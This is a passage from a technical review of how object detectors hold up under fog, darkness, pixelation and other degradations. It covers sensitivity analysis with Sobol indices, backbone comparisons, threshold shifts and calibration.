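Besides the average score, Vassilev and colleagues use the standard deviation of the five scores as a measure of uncertainty. The idea comes from *deep ensembles*, in which several networks process the same image and disagreement among them is a sign that the answer may be unreliable. Vassilev and colleagues call their version a heuristic substitute for each detector's unknown uncertainty.

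Detectors can also agree on a wrong answer. In a test on a real road at 25 mph, a person stood partly in front of a stop sign. From 39 metres down to the stopping distance of 19 metres, all five detectors gave the sign a score of about 0. The standard deviation was also close to 0, so it did not indicate the error. The average score passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. All five detectors were trained on COCO, which makes shared blind spots more likely than independent training data would.

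A low standard deviation is therefore reassuring only when the mean is high, and then it adds little information. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean μ, the standard deviation can't exceed √(μ(1 − μ)). This limit is 0.5 when the mean is 0.5, but only 0.22 when the mean is 0.95. It explains part of the narrowing that the study observed as the car neared the sign.

The average has a different weakness, because a car normally runs only one detector. Suppose four detectors score the sign at 0.95 and the fifth misses it. The average is 0.76, so the scenario passes, even though a car using the fifth detector would drive past the sign. Conversely, a detector that scores 0.95 would fail the test if the other four scored 0.4. A score of 0.75 may also be right more often from one detector than from another. To assess a particular car, one should plot its own detector's score against distance, and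 use the other detectors only to learn whether a scenario is difficult in general.

### Single changes and interactions

The way to compare several conditions in the fewest scenarios is to start from a base case and change one condition at a time. For the stop sign, this would take 14 scenarios: the base case, two other levels for each of the five weather and sun variables, and three other occlusion settings. Such a *local* analysis only describes what happens near the base case.

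An invented example shows what it can miss. Suppose a detector gives the sign these scores:

| | Day | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fog | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Fog alone lowers the detector's score from 0.9 on a clear day to 0.8, and so does darkness alone. Together they lower it to 0.3, which is 0.4 below what it would be if the two losses simply added up. This extra loss is an *interaction*, meaning that fog does more harm in the dark than in daylight. A tester who changed one condition at a time would never test a foggy night and would wrongly conclude that the detector can handle it.

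A full factorial design includes every such combination, but the number of scenarios grows quickly. With five levels instead of three for each weather and sun variable, the stop-sign test would need 12,500 scenarios. Vassilev and colleagues consider this growth a fundamental limitation of their design because it stopped them from testing more factors or finer steps.

*Covering arrays* are a compromise. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) explains that they include every combination of any two settings, or any three, at least once. Covering all pairs in the stop-sign test would take at least 12 scenarios, since each of the four occlusion settings has to occur with each of the three fog levels. Those scenarios could still miss a failure that only appears when three conditions coincide, so testers usually add randomly chosen ones.

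### Dividing up the variance with Sobol indices

A *global* sensitivity analysis varies all conditions together and calculates how much of the variation in the output is due to each. The most common measures are *Sobol indices*, which divide up the variance. If Y is the detector's score and X with subscript i is one condition, the first-order index is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

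If all four cases in the invented example are equally likely, the mean score is 0.7 and the variance is (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.4²)/4 = 0.055. Averaged over day and night, the score is 0.85 without fog and 0.55 with it. Each is 0.15 from the overall mean, so their variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the index for fog is 0.0225/0.055, or 41%. Darkness has the same index. The remaining 18% of the variance comes from the interaction between fog and darkness.

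The *total-effect index* adds a condition's interactions to its own effect. It holds all the other conditions fixed, measures how much the score still varies, and averages the result:

$$S_{Ti} = \frac{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

where the subscript ∼i means every condition except i. For fog this is 59%, or 41% plus 18%. The total-effect indices for fog and darkness add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

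These shares of the variance depend on how often each condition occurs. If fog and darkness occurred independently, each in 10% of scenes, each would account for about 37% of the variance and their interaction for about 27%. The total variance would fall by more than 90% because most scenes would be clear days, but the score on a foggy night would still be 0.3.

A condition that accounts for a large share of the variance also isn't necessarily dangerous. If fog lowers a score from 0.98 to 0.96 and nothing else has an effect, fog accounts for all the variance, but the detector still works. Sobol indices help testers decide which conditions to examine further, but testers also need the actual scores to claim that a detector is robust.

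According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on trust in simulations, Sobol indices require independent inputs and an output that is a single number. A simulator can make its inputs independent, but only by producing some unrealistic weather. The rainy night in the NIST study, for example, had heavy rain and no clouds. The indices would then describe the simulator's grid of settings, in which rain is as common under a clear sky as under a cloudy one.

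The tester has to reduce the detector's list of boxes to one number. For the stop sign, this might be the score at 25.55 metres or the distance at which the score reaches 0.75, and the two could rank the conditions differently. *Model Assisted Probability of Detection curves* (2016), which deals with finding flaws in materials, defines Sobol indices for an entire curve. The tester could do the same for a curve of score against distance.

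The usual sampling method takes N(d + 2) runs for d variables. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026), a study of wireless networks, could easily use N = 8,192 because its model was a set of formulas. With six variables, the same N would require 65,536 simulated approaches to the stop sign. But Vassilev and colleagues had already run every combination of their chosen levels, so they could have calculated the indices for those levels without further runs. They report heat maps and individual cases instead.

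### Sobol indices in perception tests

In *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a classifier that checks brand emblems in BMW's factories. They photographed an emblem with a real camera and an adjustable lamp at 100 combinations of brightness and rotation. They fitted a polynomial to the classifier's outputs and calculated the indices from its coefficients, which takes far fewer runs than direct sampling.

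Rotation alone accounted for 36.8% of the variance, brightness alone for 22.9%, and their interaction for 40.3%. A test that changed only the light or only the angle would have missed the interaction, which was the largest effect. However, the ranges were very wide. Rotation went up to 180 degrees in either direction, and an emblem on an assembly line is unlikely to be upside down, so the shares could be quite different for the angles that occur in practice.

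Before fitting the polynomial, Bahr and colleagues converted each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), because a polynomial can produce values below 0 or above 1. The same conversion reduces the interaction in the invented fog example from 18% of the variance to 10%, so a report of an interaction's share should state the scale used.

*Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Patel and Jung, 2025) applies variance-based analysis to object detection with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In the scenario, a car overtakes a cyclist in rain and fog. Heavier rain was associated with more false alarms, and stronger scattering of the laser light with more missed objects. But rain causes scattering, so the two inputs are not independent, and there is no unique way to divide the variance between them.

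The ranking of conditions also depends on which conditions the images include and how severe they are. In *Synscapes* (2018), a set of rendered street scenes, motion blur and the height of the sun had the strongest effects on a segmentation network. CARLA's cameras produce sharp images at any speed, so motion blur could not have shown up as a problem in the NIST study. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that weather and location had little effect on pedestrian detection, while distance and apparent size mattered more for camera-based detectors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the NIST results, because weather can account for much of the variation only if the test images include severe weather.

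### From the simulator to the road

CARLA's images differ visibly from photographs. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) found that the simulator's heavy rain appeared as thick, dark grey streaks, while real rain made thin, light ones, so the researchers had to build a modified version of the simulator. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather. Some of the harm they attribute to rain may therefore come from how CARLA draws it.

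A detector trained on real data can struggle with simulated data even in good weather. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) trained a LiDAR detector on real scans and found that it had difficulty detecting vehicles in some simulated ones, especially in the harder cases. The clear-weather base case in the NIST study is a useful check for this problem, since the detectors found the simulated sign without trouble. Comparisons between scenarios would still hold if the gap between simulation and reality lowered all scores equally. They become unreliable if the gap is larger in fog or rain than in clear weather, which is likely when the weather effects are the least realistic part of the simulation.

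*FogDrive* (2026) provides more realistic fog in about 660 CARLA scenes, each in clear air and at three calibrated fog densities. It calculates the fog in the camera images from a physical law for how contrast fades with distance. The simulator supplies the exact distance of every surface, whereas DetecBench's depth-aware fog relies on estimates. The study also found that PSNR and SSIM did not predict how useful an image was for detection.

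Human judgement is another way to assess realism. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), people compared two methods of adding fog to street photographs and chose the newer one as more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. These comparisons do not show whether a detector would miss the same cars in the synthetic fog as in real fog.

Testing in a second simulator can reveal results that depend on the first. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) tested a segmentation network on rendered street scenes in several kinds of weather. The network's mean IoU, which here compares regions instead of boxes, was 0.66 in clear weather, 0.37 in fog and 0.39 in rain. The fog result agrees with the NIST finding. Mean IoU was 0.69 at sunset, so a low sun did no harm, but sunset is much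 brighter than the night scenes in the NIST study.

They also tested a lane-keeping network in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, and applied filters to the camera images as the car drove. Each figure in the table is the share of 50 drives that reached the end of the road, except for the unaltered images:

| Change to the image | Udacity | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| False colour | 24% | 82% |
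| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |

Testing only in Udacity would suggest that snow is a serious problem and contrast a minor one, while testing only in Donkey Car would suggest the opposite. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is probably because the simulated cars handle differently. They also trained the network separately in each simulator, so the table compares two trained networks as well as two simulators. Neither experiment included an object detector.

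In these lane-keeping tests, a wrong output steers the car and changes the next image, so errors can build up. In the NIST study, the simulated car keeps driving at 30 mph regardless of the detectors' output. The study's stopping-distance criterion estimates whether the car could have stopped, but doesn't test whether a complete driving system would have stopped it.

Vassilev and colleagues compared their simulation with two drives on a real road in which a person partly hid the sign. At 25 mph, all the detectors missed the sign until it was too late, as in the scenarios with the ambulance. At 10 mph, the average score passed 0.75 at about 28 metres and stayed high until about 10 metres, where it suddenly fell from 0.85 to 0.15. It recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. Vassilev and colleagues count the 10 mph drive as unsafe because the score didn't stay above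 the threshold, although the sign was detected again while the car still had room to stop.

The drives confirm that late detection and sudden drops in confidence also happen outside the simulator. The study reports only a change of speed between the drives, so they don't test the findings on fog and darkness. The effect of speed is also uncertain, because there was only one drive at each speed and the person may have covered a different part of the sign in each. The simulated obstacles included a pedestrian, so a closer check would be to simulate both drives with the person in the same position and compare the confidence score at each distance.

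## Which parts of the model and which objects account for the sensitivity

The stop-sign tests varied the scene and averaged the results across detectors. Pixelation reduces one detector's accuracy by a sixth and another's by almost three-quarters. To find out why, researchers apply the same degradation to many detectors and compare those that share a part. They can also sort the results by type of object.

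### Six families of detectors, three degradations

Pathak and colleagues tested 44 versions of six families of open-vocabulary detectors: RegionCLIP, GLIP, FIBER, MM-Grounding-DINO, GLEE and YOLO-World. They used images from COCO, LVIS (COCO's photographs with labels for 1,203 classes) and ODinW-13 (13 small datasets on subjects such as mushrooms, raccoons and shellfish).

The study focuses on three degradations. Pixelation at severity s shrinks the image by a factor of 2^s in each direction and enlarges it again, so at severity 3 an 8 by 8 block of pixels keeps roughly one pixel's worth of detail. The other two are motion blur and turbulence, which imitates the shimmer of hot air. The main measure, *relative robustness*, is the share of its clean accuracy that a detector keeps, like rPC but for one degradation at a time. The table gives COCO results, with relative robustness as "share kept":

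| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | Pixelated mAP | Share kept, pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World-XL | YOLOv8 | 47.5 | 12.6 | 27% | 30% | 63% |
| GLIP-T | Swin-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% | 39% | 63% |
| GLIP-L | Swin-L | 51.2 | 34.2 | 67% | 51% | 70% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO-L | Swin-L | 53.0 | 37.6 | 71% | 54% | 73% |
| GLEE-Lite, stage 3 | ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 26.9 | 50% | 27% | 58% |
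| GLEE-Plus, stage 3 | Swin-L | 60.3 | 42.2 | 70% | 53% | 71% |
| GLEE-Pro, stage 3 | EVA-02-L | 61.7 | 51.8 | 84% | 51% | 73% |

YOLOv8 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks. Swin and EVA-02 are vision transformers, and Swin comes in sizes from T (tiny) to L (large). YOLO-World-XL and GLIP-T are about equally accurate on clean images and lose the same share of their accuracy under motion blur, but GLIP-T scores twice as high as YOLO-World-XL under pixelation. A detector's robustness to one degradation can therefore be a poor predictor of its robustness to another.

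Like rPC, the ratio can favor a less accurate detector. A version of FIBER fine-tuned to find objects from descriptive phrases scores only 15.5 on clean COCO images and 10.9 on pixelated ones, so it keeps 70% of its clean score. The ordinary FIBER keeps only 62%, although it scores 30.8 on the pixelated images.

### The backbone makes the largest difference

The three GLEE detectors allow the most controlled comparison because they share a design and a training programme and differ mainly in the backbone. Replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-L raises the share kept under turbulence from 27% to 53%. GLIP-L, MM-Grounding-DINO-L and GLEE-Plus have the same backbone but different necks and heads, and they keep between 51% and 54%. Pathak and colleagues conclude that detectors with similar backbones are similarly robust, even when their other components differ.

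The versions with Swin-L are only loosely similar, since the share they keep on COCO varies by up to 15 percentage points. Replacing Swin-T with the much larger Swin-L in MM-Grounding-DINO gains about 13 points under pixelation, so the rest of the detector and its training can matter as much as the size of the backbone.

Mao and colleagues tested the parts more directly on COCO-O. They started from two standard detectors and replaced one part at a time. The table shows the range of effective robustness, in points of mAP:

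| Part replaced | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | −0.4 to +4.3 | +0.2 to +5.1 |
| Neck | −2.0 to −0.1 | −0.9 to +0.4 |
| Head | −0.4 to +0.6 | −0.3 to +0.2 |

Robustness varies most with the choice of backbone, but a neck can also reduce it. NAS-FPN, a neck designed by automated search, raised Faster R-CNN's ordinary COCO score by 0.6 points but lowered its COCO-O score by 1.3.

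*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also found that detectors with transformer backbones are more robust to corruptions than those with convolutional ones. The exception was ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network that did about as well as the transformers. Parameter count correlated only moderately with robustness.

In the study by Pathak and colleagues, detector size correlates more strongly with robustness, at 0.68 to 0.78 on COCO for the three degradations. Some of this probably reflects the type of backbone, because the smaller detectors in the study are mostly convolutional. The researchers give more weight to depth, the number of processing blocks in a row, noting that Swin-L and EVA-02-L both have 24 blocks and are about equally robust, although EVA-02-L has 50% more parameters. Their robustness is similar under turbulence and motion blur, but under pixelation GLEE-Pro, which uses EVA-02-L,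 keeps 84%, while GLEE-Plus, which uses Swin-L, keeps only 70%.

The paper also lists Swin-B with 12 blocks, like Swin-T, but the standard Swin-B has 24. With the correct count, the pixelation results fit the depth explanation better. MM-Grounding-DINO keeps 58% with Swin-T, 68% with Swin-B and 71% with Swin-L, so the larger gain comes where the depth doubles. But Swin-B also has three times as many parameters as Swin-T, so these results can't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

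Changing how a backbone processes the image can also affect its reliance on the background. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) modified the attention mechanism, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of an image, and tested detectors on COCO objects placed against new backgrounds. The modified backbone relied less on the background. A rival design lost no accuracy on the new backgrounds, but it was less accurate throughout, and the study attributes the lack of a drop to this limited accuracy rather than to robustness.

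The text side of an open-vocabulary detector seems to matter less. Having a language model rewrite captions to mention low resolution made little difference to GLIP's performance on pixelated images. Pathak and colleagues also replaced specific class names in ODinW-13 with broad ones, such as "mushroom" for a particular kind of mushroom. This changed the share of performance kept by an average of 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the degradation. That is as large as the gap between Swin-T and Swin-L under pixelation, though they call it limited.

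### Comparing features layer by layer

To find where in the model the damage occurs, Pathak and colleagues passed clean and degraded images through GLIP, MM-Grounding-DINO and GLEE. They recorded the features after each of the backbone's four stages, after the neck, and after the fusion network, which combines image features with the text prompt. For each of the six points, they used a program called UMAP to draw the same kind of two-dimensional map as for the driving images, in which similar features appear as neighbouring dots.

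The study calls a separate cluster of degraded images an observable *feature collapse*. The name is slightly misleading because it suggests that the network has come to represent different images similarly, but a separate cluster only shows that the network represents degraded images differently from clean ones.

The dots for clean and degraded inputs were further apart in the first two stages than in the last two, and the pattern was similar in all three detectors. The map after the neck resembled the one after the last backbone stage, and the fusion network brought the dots closer together. The researchers infer that early layers are the most vulnerable, that the neck contributes little, and that exchanging information between layers helps.

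These maps can suggest where to look, but they can't establish a cause. UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring points together and can distort larger distances, so the size of a gap on the map means little. The study doesn't report a measure of overlap in the original features. Overlap also doesn't prove good perception, since a layer that produced the same output for every image would show perfect overlap.

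Separation in an early layer may also be harmless. Early layers typically respond to fine edges, which pixelation removes, so their output has to change. If the features overlap again two stages later, the network may have compensated for much of the damage.

Swapping features between clean and degraded images would be a better test. GLIP's neck draws on several backbone stages, so a tester could take one stage's features from the clean image and the others from its degraded copy, then measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. Repeating this for each stage would show which one matters most to the boxes. Pathak and colleagues do not report such an experiment. Their closest test is of the part of their GLIP-T add-on that lets the backbone's layers share information. On its own, this part raised GLIP-T's mAP in simulated fog from 21.4 to 25.8 but lowered it on real bad-weather images from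 33.8 to 33.4. Because the part also learned from driving images, neither result isolates the effect of sharing information between layers.

### Does pre-training matter?

The two main studies seem to disagree about pre-training. Pathak and colleagues found only a weak to moderate correlation between the amount of pre-training data and robustness, from 0.35 to 0.42 on COCO and from 0.22 to 0.39 on LVIS. Mao and colleagues credit large-scale pre-training with the greatest progress on COCO-O. Three detectors appear in both studies, so their results can be compared directly. Each figure is the share of the clean COCO score that the detector keeps:

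| Detector | Backbone | COCO-O | Pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP-T | Swin-T | 62% | 56% | 39% | 63% |
| FIBER-B | Swin-B | 68% | 62% | 47% | 68% |
| GLIP-L | Swin-L | 93% | 67% | 51% | 70% |

The three detectors rank in the same order in every column, but GLIP-L leads FIBER-B by 25 percentage points on COCO-O and by only 2 to 5 points under the three degradations. GLIP-L's training set includes far more captioned web images than GLIP-T's. The most likely explanation for the larger gap on COCO-O is the overlap between web training data and COCO-O that Mao and colleagues warn about. That overlap would help with sketches, but more training data cannot restore detail that pixelation has removed. This explanation is only plausible, because the comparison covers just three detectors and their backbones also differ.

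On COCO-O, the effective robustness of detectors with a Swin-L backbone ranges from +8.3 for QueryInst to +24.9 for GLIP-L, so the backbone alone can't account for robustness to unusual styles.

Pre-training also means different things in the studies. Pathak and colleagues count the data used to train the detector, but not the images used earlier to train its backbone. Mao and colleagues varied the backbone's earlier training in Faster R-CNN while keeping its ResNet-50 design fixed. Effective robustness ranged from −1.9 to +1.2, depending on the training method and the data. Pre-training the backbone on the larger ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K added 1.6 points, twice the gain from pre-training the whole detector on Objects365. Some of the effect that both studies attribute to the backbone's design may therefore come from its training images.

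*DINOv3* (2025) supports both explanations. DINOv3 is a large vision model trained on unlabelled images. Its developers froze it, so that training on COCO couldn't change it, and trained only a small detector on top. This detector beat earlier systems by a clear margin on COCO-O. Its robustness must come largely from the frozen backbone, but that includes everything the backbone had already learned.

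*WALDO* (2026) tests whether a detector shown one example of an object can find it in a cluttered scene. The researchers compared backbones by attaching the same head to each. On objects included in training, DINOv3, PE-Spatial and C-RADIOv4 all scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on the study's localisation measure. On new objects, DINOv3's score fell by 0.06 to 0.09, while the scores of the other two fell by about 0.28.

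Later training can also change robustness without a change in backbone design. Fine-tuning RegionCLIP on clean COCO images raised the share of its clean score that it kept under pixelation from 35% to 55%. For GLEE-Plus, this share fell from 82% after the first training stage to 69% after the second, which added COCO and other data. The share fell because the pixelated score rose only from 36.2 to 41.9, while the clean score rose from 44.0 to 60.4.

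### Transformer backbones and end-to-end detectors

The word "transformer" can refer to a detector's backbone or to the way the detector produces its boxes. End-to-end detectors such as DETR use attention to produce a final set of boxes without preset candidates or non-maximum suppression. These detectors can have a convolutional backbone, and Faster R-CNN can have a transformer backbone.

Mao and colleagues found DETR and its successor Deformable DETR more fragile than traditional detectors, but both had a ResNet-50 backbone. Their wider results include end-to-end detectors with Swin-L as well, and DyHead, a conventional design, with either backbone:

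| Detector | End-to-end | Backbone | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyHead | no | ResNet-50 | 42.5 | 19.3 | +0.2 |
| DETR | yes | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.8 |
| Deformable DETR | yes | ResNet-50 | 44.5 | 18.5 | −1.5 |
| DyHead | no | Swin-L | 56.2 | 35.3 | +10.0 |
| H-Deformable-DETR | yes | Swin-L | 57.6 | 41.4 | +15.5 |
| DINO | yes | Swin-L | 58.5 | 42.1 | +15.8 |

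The DINO detector is unrelated to DINOv3. With ResNet-50, the end-to-end detectors are about two points less robust than DyHead, but with Swin-L they lead it by more than five points. The table is evidence against the idea that an end-to-end design makes a detector fragile in general. It doesn't prove that the design helps, because the Swin-L versions all used extra training data, which may have differed between them.

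The corruption tests in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* show a similar split. DINO and two other end-to-end detectors generalised very poorly with ResNet-50, and end-to-end designs performed notably well only with a large Swin backbone. Mao and colleagues suspect that DETR's learned starting points for finding objects depend too heavily on the training images, but they do not establish the cause.

### Small objects and crowded images

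Even a robust detector loses more accuracy on some objects than on others. In COCO, an object is small if its area is at most 32 by 32 pixels and large if it exceeds 96 by 96. Pixelation at severity 3 leaves about four pixels' worth of detail across an object 32 pixels wide and about twelve across one 96 pixels wide. As one would expect, Pathak and colleagues found that detectors keep a larger share of their accuracy on large objects.

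Detectors were also less robust on crowded images. They were very robust when an image had a single object, but their robustness began to fall once there were more than three and levelled off at around ten. In crowded pixelated images, FIBER-B tended to put one large box around a whole group. However, crowded images usually contain smaller objects, and the study plots each property separately, so the effect of the number of objects alone remains unclear.

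A bigger backbone may not solve this problem. *DINOv3 Visual Representations for Blueberry Perception Toward Robotic Harvesting* (2026) trained detectors on frozen DINOv3 backbones of several sizes, and all of them had extremely low accuracy on clusters of berries. The study suggests the berries were too small and tightly packed for the coarse grid of patches the backbone divides an image into. It tested ordinary accuracy, not robustness, but a detector that misses small objects in clear images will also miss them in degraded ones.

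Pathak and colleagues were surprised to find that overlap between objects hardly affected robustness. This is compatible with the stop-sign tests, in which a parked ambulance badly delayed detection, because the study measured how far the annotated boxes overlap. Two people standing side by side can have overlapping boxes while both remain in plain view, and a tree in front of a car adds no overlap because COCO has no tree class. Relative robustness can also hide the effect of occlusion. If a detector finds 80% of unobstructed cars and 40% of partly hidden ones, and pixelation halves both figures, relative robustness is 50% in both cases.

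Some classes are more robust than others. Under pixelation, GLIP-T did best on parking meters, stop signs and toilets, which often appear alone. On COCO, the correlation between a class's robustness and the average size of its objects was 0.52, so size explains only about a quarter of the variation in robustness between classes. Robustness had almost no correlation with how often a class occurs. The study seems to count occurrences in the test images. If so, this result doesn't show whether classes that are rare in the training data are less robust.

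### Why the same detectors look more robust on ODinW-13

At pixelation severity 4, detectors kept about 60% of their accuracy on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO or LVIS. About 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are small, compared with about 42% in COCO, and about half of the images in ODinW-13 contain a single object, compared with about 12% in COCO.

An invented example shows how much the mix of object sizes can affect the share of accuracy a detector keeps. Suppose a detector is equally accurate on small and larger objects in clean images, and pixelation leaves it with 20% of that accuracy on small objects and 70% on larger ones. If 42% of the objects are small, it keeps 0.42 × 20% + 0.58 × 70%, or 49%, of its accuracy overall. If only 10% are small, the same detector under the same pixelation keeps 65%.

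Pathak and colleagues conclude more broadly that the type of image matters more than which objects the annotators labelled, since COCO and LVIS share their images and give similar results. But the two datasets also share their crowded scenes, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the type of image from that of the number of objects in it. A tester could check this by selecting COCO images that match ODinW-13 in the size and number of objects and measuring how much of the gap remains.

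## Missed objects, false alarms and unknown objects that average precision does not show

AP and mAP depend only on the order of a detector's scores. In the earlier example, a detector returned four boxes for three cars, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the third box was false. Suppose that haze halves every score. The order stays the same, so AP stays at 0.917, but a system that discards boxes below 0.4 now keeps one box instead of three:

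| | Clear, threshold 0.4 | Haze, threshold 0.4 | Haze, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes kept | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Recall | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Precision | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| False positives per image | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the haze, the system misses one of the two cars it had found before. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 restores the earlier result exactly, so the detector still separates the cars from the false box as well as before, and only the threshold is wrong. The COCO-C protocol computes AP separately for each corruption and severity, so mPC would not change either.

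To make such a change visible, testers can plot recall, precision and the number of false positives per image (FPPI) against the threshold. Precision alone is a poor measure of false alarms because, as in the landmine test, it also depends on how many objects the images contain. If an image contains ρ objects on average and the detector finds a share R of them, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho R}{\rho R + \text{FPPI}}$$

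A detector that finds 60% of people and raises 0.3 false alarms per image has a precision of 80% if the images contain two people on average. If only one image in five contains a person, its precision falls to 29%, even though the detector behaves the same way. False positives per image (FPPI) is therefore the safer measure for comparing two collections of images.

### How far the best threshold moves

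Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, measured these curves for one small detector, YOLOv10-Nano, which they kept fixed. They tested how well it finds people in 1,650 COCO images. Each image had 52 versions, the original and 17 degradations at severities 3, 4 and 5. Pooling the three severities of each degradation gave 18 conditions, including the clean one.

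For each condition they looked for the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 treats a missed person and a false box as equally bad. The table compares the F1 at each condition's own best threshold with the F1 at 0.264, the threshold they had chosen on clean images:

| Condition | Best threshold | F1 at 0.264 | F1 at best threshold |
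|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.272 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Fog | 0.277 | 0.810 | 0.811 |
| Snow | 0.177 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.113 | 0.441 | 0.486 |
| Glass blur | 0.079 | 0.518 | 0.586 |
| Pixelation | 0.048 | 0.354 | 0.410 |

Pixelation moves the best threshold from about 0.27 to about 0.05, so a box worth discarding in a clear image may be worth keeping in a pixelated one. But a new threshold recovers only about a tenth of the F1 lost to pixelation and about a fifth of that lost to glass blur. The halved scores in the haze example are an extreme case. Real degradations also change the order of the boxes, which no threshold can correct.

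The visible type of damage is a poor guide to the best threshold. Defocus, Gaussian and motion blur all have best thresholds between 0.17 and 0.19, but glass blur needs 0.08. Becker and colleagues also compared the whole curves for pairs of conditions. Two conditions from the same family, such as two blurs, had more similar curves than two from different families in only about 55% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Some conditions from different families had nearly identical curves, but the number of such matches depends on how one measures the distance between curves, with five among 84 pairs under one measure and none under another.

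### Estimating the curves from one unlabelled image

Plotting recall requires labels, which a system in use doesn't have. Becker and colleagues propose DOBI, which adds a small monitoring network to estimate the recall curves from the detector's internal features.

Preparing the monitor requires labelled images. The researchers degraded 7,836 training images in the 17 ways, ran the detector on them, and calculated curves of recall, precision and false positives across many thresholds for each condition. They then trained the monitor to predict the curves for each image's condition. The monitor takes the detector's feature maps at three scales, reduces each to its average and maximum values, and predicts the curves at 16 evenly spaced thresholds. Smooth interpolation gives the rest of each curve.

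One image rarely identifies its condition with certainty. With features z and a curve B for each condition w, the prediction that minimises the squared error is a weighted mixture:

$$\hat{B}(\tau) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid z)\, B_w(\tau)$$

where τ is the threshold. Suppose the features suggest pixelation with probability 0.7 and noise with probability 0.3, and recall at a threshold of 0.2 is 0.25 under pixelation and 0.35 under noise. The predicted recall is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.35, or 0.28. Confusing two conditions with similar curves therefore does little harm. The result describes the condition, not the particular image, so it can't reveal whether the detector missed someone in this photograph.

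The system can then use the threshold with the highest predicted F1. The table gives the mean F1 over the 18 conditions, with the other figures pooled over all 85,800 test images:

| Threshold | Mean F1 | Recall | Precision | FPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.264 for every image | 0.6407 | 0.512 | 0.888 | 0.148 |
| 0.175 for every image | 0.6536 | 0.556 | 0.817 | 0.285 |
| Chosen by the monitor | 0.6604 | 0.566 | 0.799 | 0.327 |
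| Best for each condition, using test labels | 0.6620 | 0.565 | 0.800 | 0.324 |

The monitor comes close to the best possible result, but the whole range is only 0.02 wide. A single lower threshold, with no monitor, achieves about two-thirds of the gain. Pooling all detections before calculating F1 shrinks the monitor's lead over that threshold to 0.0005, which could be chance. But the monitor works more evenly across conditions. On clean images, it reduces F1 only from 0.862 to 0.859, while the lower threshold reduces it to 0.847.

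In every condition, the monitor found more people but also raised more false alarms. For every 100 images, it added about 12 correct detections and 18 false ones. This increased the F1 score, but a user who has to respond to each alarm may not consider it an improvement.

A simpler design, which used a classifier to guess the degradation and then looked up the stored curves for it, did equally well. Its F1 was within 0.002 of the monitor's, even though the classifier was right for only 76% of images. Predicting whole curves helped more on images with two combined degradations, because no stored curve fitted them well. Even there, prediction beat the lookup on only 46% of the combinations, but its average error was lower because it avoided large mistakes.

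The monitor's training images included all 17 degradations, so the main test does not show how it handles new ones. Becker and colleagues also tested it with one type at a time left out of training. For unseen Gaussian noise, the average error in the predicted precision-recall curve was 0.085, much lower than the 0.229 from always predicting the average curve. Training on three other kinds of noise probably helped. For unseen glass blur, the monitor's error was 0.161, compared with 0.099 for the average curve, so a monitor can be less accurate than this simple baseline under conditions its developers didn't anticipate.

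Curve error improved similarly on two larger detectors, but the monitor failed on one of them, YOLO11-m, under pixelation. The best threshold there was about 0.005, which fell between the monitor's first two reference points, 0 and 0.067. The monitor set the threshold to 0 for over 99% of the pixelated images, which produced about 1.8 false boxes per image. On real driving photographs grouped by scene and time of day, the monitor beat the average curve, but the practical gains were small.

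### Calibration under shift

A user could set a threshold more easily if scores were probabilities. A detector is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the boxes to which it gives a probability of 0.8 for "pedestrian" contain a pedestrian. Halving all of a calibrated detector's scores would leave AP unchanged, but the detector would no longer be calibrated, since boxes with a score of 0.4 would be correct 80% of the time.

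At the University of Kassel, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, measured calibration for DETR and Faster R-CNN. They sorted the predictions for each class k into bins m by probability, and compared each bin's mean probability with the share that was correct:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{m}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{|E|}\big(\text{correct}_{m,k}-\text{probability}_{m,k}\big)^2}$$

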